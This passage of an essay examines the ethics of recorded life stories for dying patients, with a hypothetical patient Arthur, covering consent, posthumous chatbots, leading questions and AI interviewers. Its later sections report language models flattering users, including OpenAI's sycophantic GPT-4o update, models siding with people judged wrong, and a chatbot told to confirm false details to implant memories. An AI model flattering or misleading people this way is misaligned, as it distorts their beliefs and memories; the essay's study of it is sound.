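A posthumous chatbot imitates a dead person in conversation, drawing on what they wrote or recorded. In 2023 a newspaper reported that a man in Shanghai had built one of his grandmother. Araújo (2025), in *Metabioethics and ChatGPT-based posthumous memories at the service of palliative medicine*, a letter to a medical journal, proposes that terminally ill people should train such chatbots themselves. He argues that this would be more legitimate than the Shanghai chatbot because the person would have consented, and more credible because they would have helped shape the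 answers. He also thinks the practice could comfort patients and ease their relatives' grief. The letter is speculative and offers no evidence of either benefit.

Araújo is right that it is better to ask the person first than to let relatives decide afterwards, but it is hard to consent to what a chatbot might say. Arthur can hear every sentence of a four-page document and object to any of them, but he can't check what a chatbot will tell Susan in ten years when she asks whether he loved her mother. An hour of speech comes to perhaps 8,000 words, and if he didn't address that in them, the program will invent an answer, in his voice, to the question that matters most to her.

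Araújo would also accept authorisation through a legal representative. This is weaker still, because a representative may be able to decide what happens to Arthur's papers but has no special knowledge of what he would have said.

The facilitator should therefore ask about chatbots explicitly and treat silence as a refusal. The hospice can honor a refusal itself, but it can't stop Susan from pasting four pages into a chatbot and asking it to talk like her father. She may hesitate, though, if she knows he didn't want it.

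### When the patient dies before approving

One of the Danish patients died the day after her interview, before she had approved her document, but her relatives were adamant that they wanted it. Houmann and colleagues consulted the local ethics committee, finished the text and removed potentially controversial elements.

There is a good case for finishing it. The woman had used some of her last hours of strength to leave something for other people, and destroying the interview would have defeated that purpose. She would quite likely have given her approval, and her family could never have replaced the interview. Similarly, we don't usually think a daughter should burn her mother's unfinished letter because her mother died before signing it.

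But patients speak more loosely in an interview than in a letter because they expect to correct the text later. Several people in the same Danish study worried that they had forgotten someone or phrased a message hurtfully, and the therapists reassured them that editing would fix this. This patient never got the chance to correct her text. Her relatives, however sincere, were not neutral, because they included the people she was most likely to have had second thoughts about.

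The cuts are harder to defend than the decision to finish. There was a real reason for them, because they protected the family from remarks that the patient might have withdrawn. But nobody could ask her, and the controversial part of an interview may be what a patient most wanted to pass on. If the same rule were applied to Arthur, the drinking would be cut first. Susan would receive a pleasant page about driving lessons and think it was everything her father had to say to her.

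On balance, it was right to give the family something. If a patient left no instructions, an editor should cut only what could seriously harm someone, such as a claim about who a child's father is, and leave in what is merely awkward. Whoever hands over the document should tell the family that the patient had not checked it and, if anything was cut, say that too. The family may not like hearing this, but they will know what they are reading.

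As a remedy, the Danish team then had the therapist ask each patient, after the interview, what they would prefer to happen if they became too ill to finish. The researchers thought the answer would also give the therapist permission to edit out hurtful passages, but a patient who says "give it to my wife" has said nothing about cuts, so the therapist needs to ask about those too.

Schuelke and Rubenstein agree on a plan at the first meeting, as their training in dignity therapy advised. The question is worth asking then and again at the end of the interview, since a patient may never get that far, and one who does will know by then what there is to worry about. The question will come up fairly often. About a quarter of the patients who joined the 2011 trial died or became too ill to finish, and at the German units the median time from introduction to finished document was 15 days.

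### What relatives say afterwards

McClement, Chochinov and colleagues (2007), in *Dignity Therapy: Family Member Perspectives*, sent a questionnaire to relatives of patients who had died after having the therapy. Sixty completed it, and 78% said the document had helped them in their grief, which is the figure people usually quote. The German team used a translation of the same questionnaire. Bentley, O'Connor and colleagues (2014), in *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effectiveness of dignity therapy for family carers*, put similar statements to 18 Australians whose spouses or partners had motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body and usually kills within a few years.

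| Relatives who agreed that | Bereaved relatives, 2007 (60) | German relatives (25 or 26) | Motor neurone disease carers (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the therapy helped the patient | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| it reduced the patient's suffering | 43% | 54% | 39% |
| it or the document helped them in their grief (carers: "during this time of our life") | 78% | 52% | 50% |
| it or the document will go on being a comfort | 77% | 64% | 72% |
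| they would recommend the therapy | 95% | 92% | 78% |

The 78% looks high beside the German figure, but only one of the 25 German relatives disagreed, and 11 were undecided. Some of the German relatives may have answered while the patient was still alive, which would make a question about grief hard to answer. None of the three studies had a comparison group of relatives without a document, and relatives hurt by a document might well not return a form to the team that produced it. The safest reading is that most relatives are glad to have the document and at least half find it helpful at a bad time.

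The carers in Australia were more divided than their column suggests. Half agreed that the therapy had helped them and four disagreed. Six felt closer to their partner because of it and six did not. One described the document as a source of "information and inspiration". Another wrote that she put her husband first, yet "didn't feel very appreciated or loved" when she read it. One carer complained that the exercise had drawn attention to the end when they were trying to enjoy the time left. Bentley and colleagues suspect that these reactions depend on how far a carer has accepted the coming death and how good the relationship was beforehand. Taking part in the sessions made little difference.

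A facilitator who helps a patient write to a spouse should notice if the story leaves the spouse out. This may be an oversight that the patient would be horrified to discover, and one neutral question can reveal it. If the patient intended the omission, it should stay.

A few relatives in the 2011 trial were unhappy with the document. Some said the patient had been too ill to answer properly, and others felt that the answers gave a distorted image of the patient. The trial reported these complaints as its only safety issue. The researchers advise against offering the therapy to people who are confused, but this will not prevent every such complaint. Susan might fail to recognise her father in the document because he was confused that day, or because he had never talked like that to her before. If a model edited the text, some of the phrasing might also be the model's. Comparing the document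 with the recording, if it still exists, would show whether the editing is to blame.

Similar worries came up in care homes. Ounalli and colleagues summarise interviews with 14 people, mainly family members, who had received residents' documents. The recipients were glad to have learned something new about the resident, and those who were bereaved found comfort in the documents. But a few relatives or residents were concerned about negative references, omissions, inaccuracies or ongoing family matters. Ounalli and colleagues reply that the editing session is meant to address these problems. This is a fair answer to the residents' worries, but it doesn't help a relative, because the resident approves the document and may have approved the exact sentence the relative objects to.

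There is less evidence on measured distress. In the Zurich trial, Seiler and colleagues followed caregivers until three months after the death and found no significant differences between the therapy groups and standard care, though fewer than half of the caregivers were still responding by then. The caregivers had nonetheless rated the therapy's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 4. Velasco Yanez and colleagues report that some studies of versions adapted for families found less anxiety and depression among relatives, while another found no difference in psychological wellbeing.

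### Relatives who join in

A relative in the room can supply a name or a date, or speak for someone who has lost their voice. Twelve of the 18 Australian carers helped with the interview or the editing. Ten added to the story when their partner asked them to, and one expanded on answers that his wife had written on a whiteboard. Another gave the entire interview for her husband, who sat beside her but could no longer speak or write. The documents were about the same length with or without help, averaging 20 pages with it and 23 without.

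Hall and colleagues let a relative listen or join in, but they agree on the role with the patient beforehand, and the therapist makes sure the patient leads. In Zurich, too, the therapists told both parties that the patient's account came first. Even with these rules, people talk differently in front of their families. With Susan in the room, Arthur might leave out the drinking, or he might finally talk about it because she is there. The facilitator can't know which, so they should see him alone at least once and ask what he would prefer. Three of the Australians with motor neurone disease did not want to ask their partners to take part, and nobody should have to give a reason for that.

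The document also shouldn't attribute one person's words to another. Suppose Arthur says he drank until Susan was twelve or thirteen, and Susan says, "Fifteen, Dad." If he nods, the facilitator can ask him to say it himself. If he doesn't, the document can give his version, or both with their names attached, but it shouldn't have Arthur say "fifteen". An editing model told to write a smooth first-person story could easily do this, especially if the transcript doesn't mark who is speaking, so the transcript needs speaker labels that a person has checked.

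### People in the story who never agreed to be in it

Arthur can't describe his life without describing other people's. When he says that Susan's mother "kept it all going", he compliments her and also tells readers what her marriage was like. Bentley and colleagues list this among the ethical difficulties of their study. They had to limit the harm that a document's contents or omissions could do to the extended family.

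It would be wrong to require everyone's permission, because people could then stop Arthur from admitting that he had treated them badly or from mentioning that they had mistreated him. Nobody needs consent to write about a marriage in a letter to their daughter, and a document for one reader is close to that. But people take a typed and approved document more seriously than a remark at the kitchen table. It is also easy to copy, and the author will be dead by the time anyone wants to dispute it.

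The more people who will read a story, the stronger the claims of the people in it. Susan's mother has little ground to object to a page that only Susan will see. She would have much more if the hospice wanted to put it on its website or a company wanted to use it to train an AI model, and Arthur's consent alone shouldn't be enough for either. Some facts, such as another person's diagnosis or a child's parentage, are not really his to share, even with one reader. The facilitator can ask him whether Susan already knows and whether the person concerned would mind her knowing. If Arthur still wants to include the fact, he and the facilitator can work out the wording during editing.

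Such revelations are probably rare. The German therapists asked 23 patients whether there were specific things they wanted their family to know, and 17 gave answers such as "I don't have any secrets" or "I think they know everything". The facilitator should still explain before the recording starts what they could not keep confidential, such as information that a child is currently in danger.

### Documents that relatives make

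If a patient can no longer take part, or has already died, relatives sometimes tell the story instead. Maddie Dibello, a nine-year-old who could not speak, died before her family could meet Schuelke and Rubenstein to make a document. Within a week, her parents and three sisters returned to the hospital and spent an hour laughing and telling stories about her, which they said made them feel peaceful. Schuelke and Rubenstein found it difficult to turn five voices into one text. Only the mother attended the editing session, so the other four did not approve the final version, although it represents all five of them.

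*It seemed I was having a conversation with him* (Julião, Simões and Chochinov, 2025) describes a tryout of dignity therapy questions written for bereaved people. The three participants had lost a father, a husband and a wife one to five years earlier. They worked through the questions alone, over three days to a week. Two wrote down and kept their answers, while the son answered aloud without keeping a record. All three described it as painful at first and then consoling. The widower apologised to his wife for things he regretted, and a few months later he made the trip to Paris they had never managed to take.

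The accounts are moving, but there are only three, and all come from relatives of Julião's own patients. The widower said he went along with it because he trusted the doctor who had looked after his wife. Two of the three had been unable to hold a proper funeral during the pandemic, so they may have especially needed some kind of farewell. The accounts don't show how a relative with angrier memories would get on.

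Julião and colleagues suggest that relatives could also speak for adults who have lost the capacity to tell their own story. This has been done before, but it produces a different kind of document. In an early care-home study that Ounalli and colleagues describe, 12 residents spoke for themselves and relatives spoke for 11 others. The relatives talked about residents' personal qualities and important roles much more than the residents who spoke for themselves did.

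A relative's document is valuable as long as it is clear who is speaking. The Houston questions for relatives include what the child would say if they could speak now. A mother can answer this without deceiving anyone, but if an editor or a model rewrites her answer in the first person as though the child were speaking, the family has a quotation the child never said. If Arthur becomes too ill to go on, Susan could make a document about him under her own name.

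### A consent record for Arthur

The facilitator writes all of Arthur's decisions on one page with him, in his words where possible, and reads the page back to him.

> Tuesday, 10.30 a.m. Arthur is wide awake. I asked him what this is for and he said, "So Susan's got it from me." I read him this statement and he agreed to it: "I want to record my life story. I can stop whenever I like and it won't change my care. It's for Susan. She gets one copy after I've gone, in an envelope, and she can open it or not. I might give it to her sooner. Nobody else gets one. The facilitator asks the questions. A computer program types up the recording and suggests a shorter version, and the facilitator checks both against the recording. Put a line at the end so Susan knows. The recording stays on the hospice's own computer until the story is printed, then wipe it. I don't want her hearing the bits I took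 out. No company is to train a program on it. Nobody is to make a talking version of me. If I die or get too muddled before I've heard it, give Susan what I said. Take out the ums and nothing else. Write on it that I never checked it. Leave in the bad bits about me. I'll be talking about her mother. If I start on something that's hers to tell, stop me and ask." Check again on Thursday before we record. Go over the part about dying before he hears it once more after the interview, when he knows what he has said.

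## The interview: asking without leading

On Thursday the facilitator records the interview with Arthur. The whole document will be made from this recording, so the story needs to be his own. An interviewer can make it less his without saying anything false, by asking a question that already contains part of the answer.

### The questions and what they are for

Hall and colleagues print the standard dignity therapy questions in the protocol for their London trial. In paraphrase:

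| Question | What it is for |
|---|---|
| What do you remember most about your life, or think was most important? When did you feel most alive? | Lets the patient choose where to start. The second version helps people who freeze when asked for a life history. |
| What would you like your family to know or remember about you? | Turns the patient's mind to the readers. |
| What roles have you had in your family, at work or elsewhere? Why did they matter, and what did you accomplish in them? | Brings back the person other people knew before the illness. |
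| What are you proudest of? | Gives the patient a chance to claim some credit. |
| Is there anything you still need to say to the people you love, or want to say again? | Makes room for thanks, apologies and declarations of love. |
| What do you hope for them? | Lets the patient talk about a future they won't see. |
| What have you learned about life, and what advice would you pass on? | Meets the wish to guide the people who come after. |
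| Are there any words, or even instructions, that might comfort your family? | Gives relatives something to turn to after the death. |
| Is there anything else you would like to include? | Catches whatever the list has missed. |

The questions on the list best suit a life that went well. They cover pride, accomplishments and hopes, but none mentions regret. This is partly sensible, because a facilitator with an hour shouldn't probe for guilt that the patient may not have time to work through. But a patient who wants to say "I wasn't much of a father" has to do so in answer to a question about something else, perhaps the one about roles. An interviewer expecting accomplishments could easily treat it as a wrong answer and move on.

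### Following the patient's lead

The London therapist follows patients' cues and helps them organise their thoughts by asking what came first and how one event led to another.

Questions about the order of events can bring out a good deal. Arthur says he drank until Susan was twelve or thirteen, and that he taught her to drive in the depot yard. Because the yard is private land, she could have been much younger than 17, the minimum age for driving a car on the road in Britain. "How old was Susan when you taught her?" is an ordinary question about dates. The answer will show whether he was still drinking at the time, and he can make that connection himself if he wants to.

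Five of the 20 patients whom Houmann and colleagues interviewed in Denmark found it hard to choose which experiences to talk about, though with encouragement all but one found an answer. The team advises therapists to play down phrases like "most important", which make the task sound like an exam. If a patient is worried about leaving something out, the therapist can spend a few minutes on names, dates and places before going back to the larger subjects.

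Interviews in the London protocol last 30 to 60 minutes. When a patient's condition gets worse, the therapist reschedules up to three times before gently withdrawing them from the study. If Arthur's answers get shorter or he loses track of what he was saying, the facilitator can tell him where they have got to and stop for the day. But he may not be well enough for another session, so the facilitator should ask about "anything you still need to say" in the first twenty minutes, rather than work down the list in order and reach it when he is exhausted.

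### What Danish staff feared and what patients minded

Before trying the questions on patients, Houmann and colleagues showed them to four nurses, three doctors, two chaplains and a psychologist, none of whom had experience of dignity therapy. They generally liked the questions, but nine of the ten thought some were too confronting, because words such as "permanent" and "most alive" hint at the coming death. Eight thought that many of the questions might be too demanding. They also expected Danes to be uncomfortable praising themselves.

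The 20 patients all had incurable cancer, and their median survival after the interview was 57 days. They gave almost no sign of finding the questions too confronting. This is reassuring, but their interview was gentler than the one the professionals had judged. The Danish version divides the list into 12 questions, and the therapists asked an average of 6.5 of them. They asked only four patients when they had felt most alive, and they reworded the question about what patients had accomplished in their roles every time they used it. Houmann also conducted eight of the interviews and analysed the results, although a colleague took part in the analysis to limit bias.

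The professionals were right about self-praise. Two patients refused to say how they wanted to be remembered, because that was for their relatives to decide. Two more were uncomfortable with the word "accomplishments", and eight would admit to pride only in their children. The team suspects that these answers reflect the Jante Law, a Scandinavian social code that disapproves of thinking yourself special. They changed "most proud of" to "most happy with" and, in the same question, "accomplished" to "done". Arthur might well prefer the Danish version too, because a bus mechanic can answer "What did you get done at the depot?" without boasting.

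The word "instructions" caused the most trouble. Five patients objected to it, often interrupting the therapist, and so never heard the rest of the question, which invited them to leave some words of comfort. The team replaced the opening with "Is there anything you could say". The name of the therapy also put some people off, including one patient who said, "I have never strived for dignity."

### How a question can plant a memory

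People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and they can build in something they have just heard. In an experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used the word "hit" or "contacted". Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory is to slip a falsehood into a question that seems to be about something else.

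Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested this technique with a chatbot. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot. Afterwards everyone took a memory test that included the five false details, and nearly all took it again a week later.

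| Group | False details accepted immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot reading out the same questions from a script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also replied to each answer, using GPT-4 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had told the last chatbot to confirm false details and elaborate on them. When someone agreed about the camera, it said they were correct and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

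The misleading questions seem to have done more harm than the replies. The scripted chatbot gave no feedback, yet people who used it accepted 16 percentage points more of the false details than people who had answered no questions. The confirming replies added about another ten points. An interviewer can therefore change an answer without ever commenting on it. The replies also affected how sure people were. Those who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had answered no questions, and they were still more confident a week later.

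This is close to a worst case, since nobody would tell a life-story interviewer to mislead people. The participants were also healthy adults recalling a stranger's robbery. Any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale counted as a false memory, so some people may simply have believed the chatbot, which had said it worked for the police.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested subtler falsehoods. Its 180 participants read a news article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read a summary of the article, others discussed it with GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the discussions mixed false points in with the true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation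 by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and that the difference could have been due to chance. So the danger seems to come from combining false material with conversation.

The two experiments had different results for confidence. In the second, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their memories than people in the other conditions. The difference may be because the chatbot in the first experiment kept telling people they were right.

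Neither experiment involved personal memories, but those can be changed too. Arthur would surely notice if someone suggested that he had a son, but the small details of an afternoon fifty years ago are much easier to change. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant a false memory, and 30.4% of the 423 participants came to remember the event. The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and an exercise in imagining the event, with no photograph of it. Saying "Close your eyes and picture the yard. Can you see her face?" is uncomfortably close to that exercise, even though it sounds like a kind way to help someone remember.

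Altered photographs can also create false memories. In another experiment from the MIT Media Lab, people looked at pictures and later saw either the same pictures or versions that AI had edited or turned into videos. Those who saw videos made from edited pictures had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. Families often bring photographs to a life-story interview, and some now use AI to restore or animate them, so the facilitator should ask for the original prints.

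### Three questions for Arthur

Here are three natural follow-ups to what Arthur said about his family, all of them leading.

The question "Did you stop because you saw what it was doing to Susan?" suggests a motive that reflects well on Arthur. He might have stopped drinking because of a doctor's warning, or because the depot threatened to sack him. If he is tired, "I suppose so" is the easiest answer, and Susan will then read that he did it for her. A neutral version is "You said you drank till Susan was twelve or thirteen. What happened then?"

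Asking "Was her mother angry with you all those years?" would introduce anger, which he hasn't mentioned. Her mother might have been frightened or worn out, or she might have covered for him cheerfully. The facilitator could instead ask, "You said her mother kept it all going. What did she do?" He will probably talk about meals, rent and excuses to the neighbours, and those details are more useful to Susan than one word for a feeling.

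"Was Susan nervous the first time she took the Bedford out on the road?" has the same structure as the question about the robbers' car. It seems to be about nerves, but it also implies that Susan drove the Bedford on the road, when Arthur mentioned only the yard. "What do you remember about teaching her?" leaves him to say where they went and how she felt.

The neutral versions stick to what Arthur has already said, in his own words where possible. They still steer him, because the facilitator has to choose which to ask first. Starting with the driving lets him avoid the drinking, while starting with the drinking may leave him too tired to talk about the driving. The facilitator can let him choose by asking which he would like to talk about. If he says he doesn't remember, the facilitator should accept that answer and not prompt him for a better one.

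### How model interviewers work

A language model can keep asking plausible questions for as long as anyone wants to talk, but it doesn't plan an interview unless its designers make it. *GuideLLM* reports that when ordinary models conducted interviews for an autobiography, more than half of the exchanges checked were repetitive or irrelevant.

GuideLLM divides McAdams's Life Story Interview into 23 sessions with a few starting questions each. Some sessions cover loss and regret, which the dignity therapy list leaves out. As the person talks, the software records each event with its date and the people involved, and links it to earlier ones. It uses these links to suggest new questions, for instance about someone who keeps coming up. A summary of each conversation carries over to the next. A second model estimates what the speaker is feeling, and how strongly, so the interviewer can respond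 with sympathy.

GuideLLM's designers first tested it on simulated people. GPT-4-turbo played Barack Obama, the Australian writer Catherine Helen Spence and Jane Eyre, answering from their books. GuideLLM's interviews covered 85.7% of the dates of important events in Obama's memoir, against 57.1% for the best of the ordinary models. The advantage shrank with real people. Forty-five volunteers on an American university campus talked to GuideLLM and to plain GPT-4o for eight minutes each about a happy childhood memory. More of them preferred GuideLLM for fluency, by 40% to 33%, but more preferred GPT-4o for comfort, by 40% to 31%. With 45 people, the differences amount to three or four votes. The designers acknowledge that eight minutes on one happy memory is a poor test of a system designed for 23 sessions. The test also didn't cover how the software handles regret.

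In StorySage, by Talaei and colleagues, the component that takes notes also prepares follow-ups in the background, so people don't wait long for the next question. It discards any follow-up that resembles a question the person has already answered. The interviewer goes deeper when an answer shows interest and changes the subject when the person gives a flat answer or skips the question.

The researchers tested StorySage with 28 freelancers, mostly under 55. Half began with StorySage and half with a simpler interviewer that followed a fixed outline of McAdams's questions. On seven-point scales, StorySage's median rating was one point higher for natural conversation and two points higher for letting people guide the interview. But some people found it asked too much about one topic, and one said she had to force it to move on.

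StorySage's rule about flat answers would be risky at a bedside. If Arthur says he drank and then goes quiet, the software could classify his silence as boredom and ask about his schooldays. A person sitting with him might see that he was working up to something and wait for him to continue.

The test closest to hospice care took place in an American emergency department, where 55 patients with an average age of 74 talked to an AI model, ED GOAL-AI, about what mattered to them in their care. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* reports that 20 qualified because of a serious illness, including nine with cancer that had spread, and the other 35 because they were at least 70. The paper doesn't give the number who were dying. The model asked five set questions, such as what a good day looked like and what would matter most if time became short,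 and could ask for clarification up to twice when an answer was brief or unclear.

Forty-nine patients finished, in four and a half minutes on average. Of the other six, one asked to stop, one was interrupted by clinical staff, and four had conversations that failed for technical reasons. In one of these four, the model made statements about the patient's diagnosis, which its instructions prohibited. All four failures happened among the first 23 patients. The researchers traced them to a fault in how the software kept track of the conversation, and saw no more after fixing it.

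Patients rated how well the model had heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, against 4.49 for their own doctors. The gap was not statistically significant, but a study this size could miss a real difference. Research staff were in the room throughout. In several early conversations, the model told tearful patients "I completely understand", which doctors learn not to say.

In these studies, only the Danish patients were clearly near death, and their interviewers were human. The volunteers who told their life stories to a model were not recruited for an illness, and the seriously ill patients who talked to a model spent about five minutes discussing their care.

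### What a model does when nobody has trained it to interview

A hospice or a family that tries this on its own will probably use an ordinary voice model with a page of instructions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same setup in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, where an OpenAI model from June 2025 interviewed 15 students about their use of AI. The researchers classified all 428 of the model's turns.

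Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had at least two, and the students often answered the first and forgot the rest. Only 4.9% of all turns asked for an example or more detail. The students' answers to the model were about as long as their later answers to a human researcher, but some said they had gone into less depth with the model because they felt less social pressure. Newer models may follow instructions better, and Zhang and colleagues present their figures as a snapshot of one version.

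The model also mistook pauses for the end of an answer and interrupted people. This would be worse for someone short of breath, who may stop mid-sentence. The emergency department team slowed their model's speech by 10%, made it wait longer before replying, and counted only two interruptions in 55 conversations. These changes are easy, and anyone using a voice model with a dying person should insist on them.

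Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, worked much harder to keep a model from leading. Their interviewer uses a psychological method in which a beeper goes off at random moments and people describe what was in their mind at that instant. They first had a model study the transcripts of the method's founder, Russell Hurlburt, and imitate him, but it accepted answers too readily, missed unclear descriptions and tried to please people.

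They then worked with Hurlburt to write out the judgements an expert makes before speaking. After every answer, the new version assesses how clear the description was and sorts what the person has said into things that are established, uncertain or ruled out. Anything new counts as uncertain until the person has made it clear. The model then asks a single question in the person's own words, often including "if anything" so that "nothing" is a possible answer. It is instructed not to praise people, confirm their interpretations or press anyone who says "I don't know". It also keeps track of tiredness and offers to stop if someone is distressed.

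Nobody has formally compared this interviewer with human experts, and a person's thoughts at the moment a beeper sounded are a much narrower subject than a marriage. Still, imitation alone failed, which suggests that giving a model some good dignity therapy transcripts to copy would not be enough.

### A fixed list or free follow-ups

If the questions are fixed, someone can check each one for hidden assumptions before a patient hears it, and the patient can read them all in advance. Porchlight's *Legacy Stories for Hospice Volunteer Programs* describes this approach. At the software's slowest pace setting, a volunteer moves from one question to the next by hand. The company considers a ten-minute visit a good one.

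But a fixed list of questions can't adapt to what someone says. If Arthur admits to the drinking and the next question is about his first job, he may conclude that nobody wants to hear about the drinking. Follow-up questions avoid this, but nobody has checked their wording beforehand. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers in survey research, notes that none of the three studies it covers reported the software inventing questions or asking them out of order. It also cites two studies in which follow-up questions from language models seemed to improve the depth of answers, but concludes that the quality of such questions is still unclear.

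StorySage's ratings are the best evidence here for adaptive questions, but they aren't conclusive. The simpler system also didn't let people choose the next session's topics or edit the draft, so the follow-up questions may not be the only reason StorySage was rated higher. The freelancers were also rating how the conversation felt, and a leading question can feel like good listening because it shows that the interviewer has been imagining the scene.

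A sensible interview with a dying person uses a fixed list of main questions and a few follow-ups that introduce nothing new, such as "What happened then?", "Who else was there?" and "Is there more to say about that?" A model could choose among these with little risk, and an inexperienced human interviewer could use the same list. In either case, someone should be in the room to notice when the patient is tired or upset and to judge when to break a silence.

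The transcript should keep the interviewer's questions as well as the answers. If Arthur says "yes" when the interviewer asks whether it was raining, an editor can turn this into "It was raining that day", and the sentence will look like his own memory. If the transcript includes the question, anyone checking the draft can see who first mentioned the rain.

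## Comfort and flattery

An interviewer has to respond to what people say as well as ask questions. When Arthur says he wasn't much of a father, the interviewer has a second or two to reply, and many people would tell him it can't have been that bad. Language models often do the same, largely because of how companies train them.

### Why models flatter

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Its developer then trains it to be a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several criteria, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

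Rewarding answers that people like is reasonable, since people usually dislike wrong or useless ones. But people also like agreement. If they give slightly higher marks to answers that side with them, the model gradually learns to side with people, even if nobody intended that.

OpenAI wrote its account after releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The training had included a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. The tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

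OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. So a sycophantic model would not necessarily cheer Arthur up. If he says that Susan has never forgiven him, it might tell him that of course she has, or agree that some things are unforgivable, with no evidence of what she thinks in either case.

A company selling life-story software could easily repeat the mistake. Patients would rate the interview and the draft, and they would probably score gentler versions higher. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That makes sense for people who will use a chatbot for years and may come to regret its advice. Arthur has only weeks to live, so Susan is the person most likely to discover that the software flattered him, and the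 company probably won't ask her for a rating.

### Measuring flattery

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the person, including their actions and self-image. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and a model replies "You did what's right for you," the model flatters the person by contradicting them. A test that looked only for agreement would miss this, and would also miss a model telling Arthur that he was a fine father.

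The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of text. The first set was 3,027 requests for advice, and the models endorsed what the person had done or proposed 48% more often than human advisers did. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

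The human advisers were unusual listeners. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Both have audiences that may enjoy bluntness. A hospice nurse might affirm people much more often, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a model would flatter Arthur more than a human interviewer would.

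Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

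| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. These letters are the part of the study most like a legacy document, which is often partly a letter.

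The experiments had no neutral group. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared flattery only with criticism. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. An interviewer shouldn't criticise Arthur, so the comparison that matters most for him, between flattery and neutral replies, is missing. He might also take a plain "What happened then?" as approval, but that would be his own interpretation, and the transcript would show that nobody had told him that what he did was all right.

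People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and they often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The first group trusted the writer more, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally. So telling Arthur that he is talking to a program probably won't protect him from flattery.

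None of these experiments involved dying people, and the participants' average age was 38. Someone who is exhausted and frightened may be easier to sway than they were, or may no longer care about praise from a machine, but nobody has tested either possibility.

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are also getting old. They include GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI still offered it then to businesses building their own products, so a hospice should ask a supplier which model its software runs on. Newer models may flatter less, but their manner keeps changing. The notes list five updates to the style or tone of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's published rules, including those on honesty, in *Introducing Model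 Spec Evals*. A hospice can run a simpler test by giving the exact version it plans to use a few sentences like Arthur's, several times each, and reading the replies. It should repeat the test after every update.

### Warmth and accuracy

Few people would want a cold voice at a bedside, but training a model to be warm can make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

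The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

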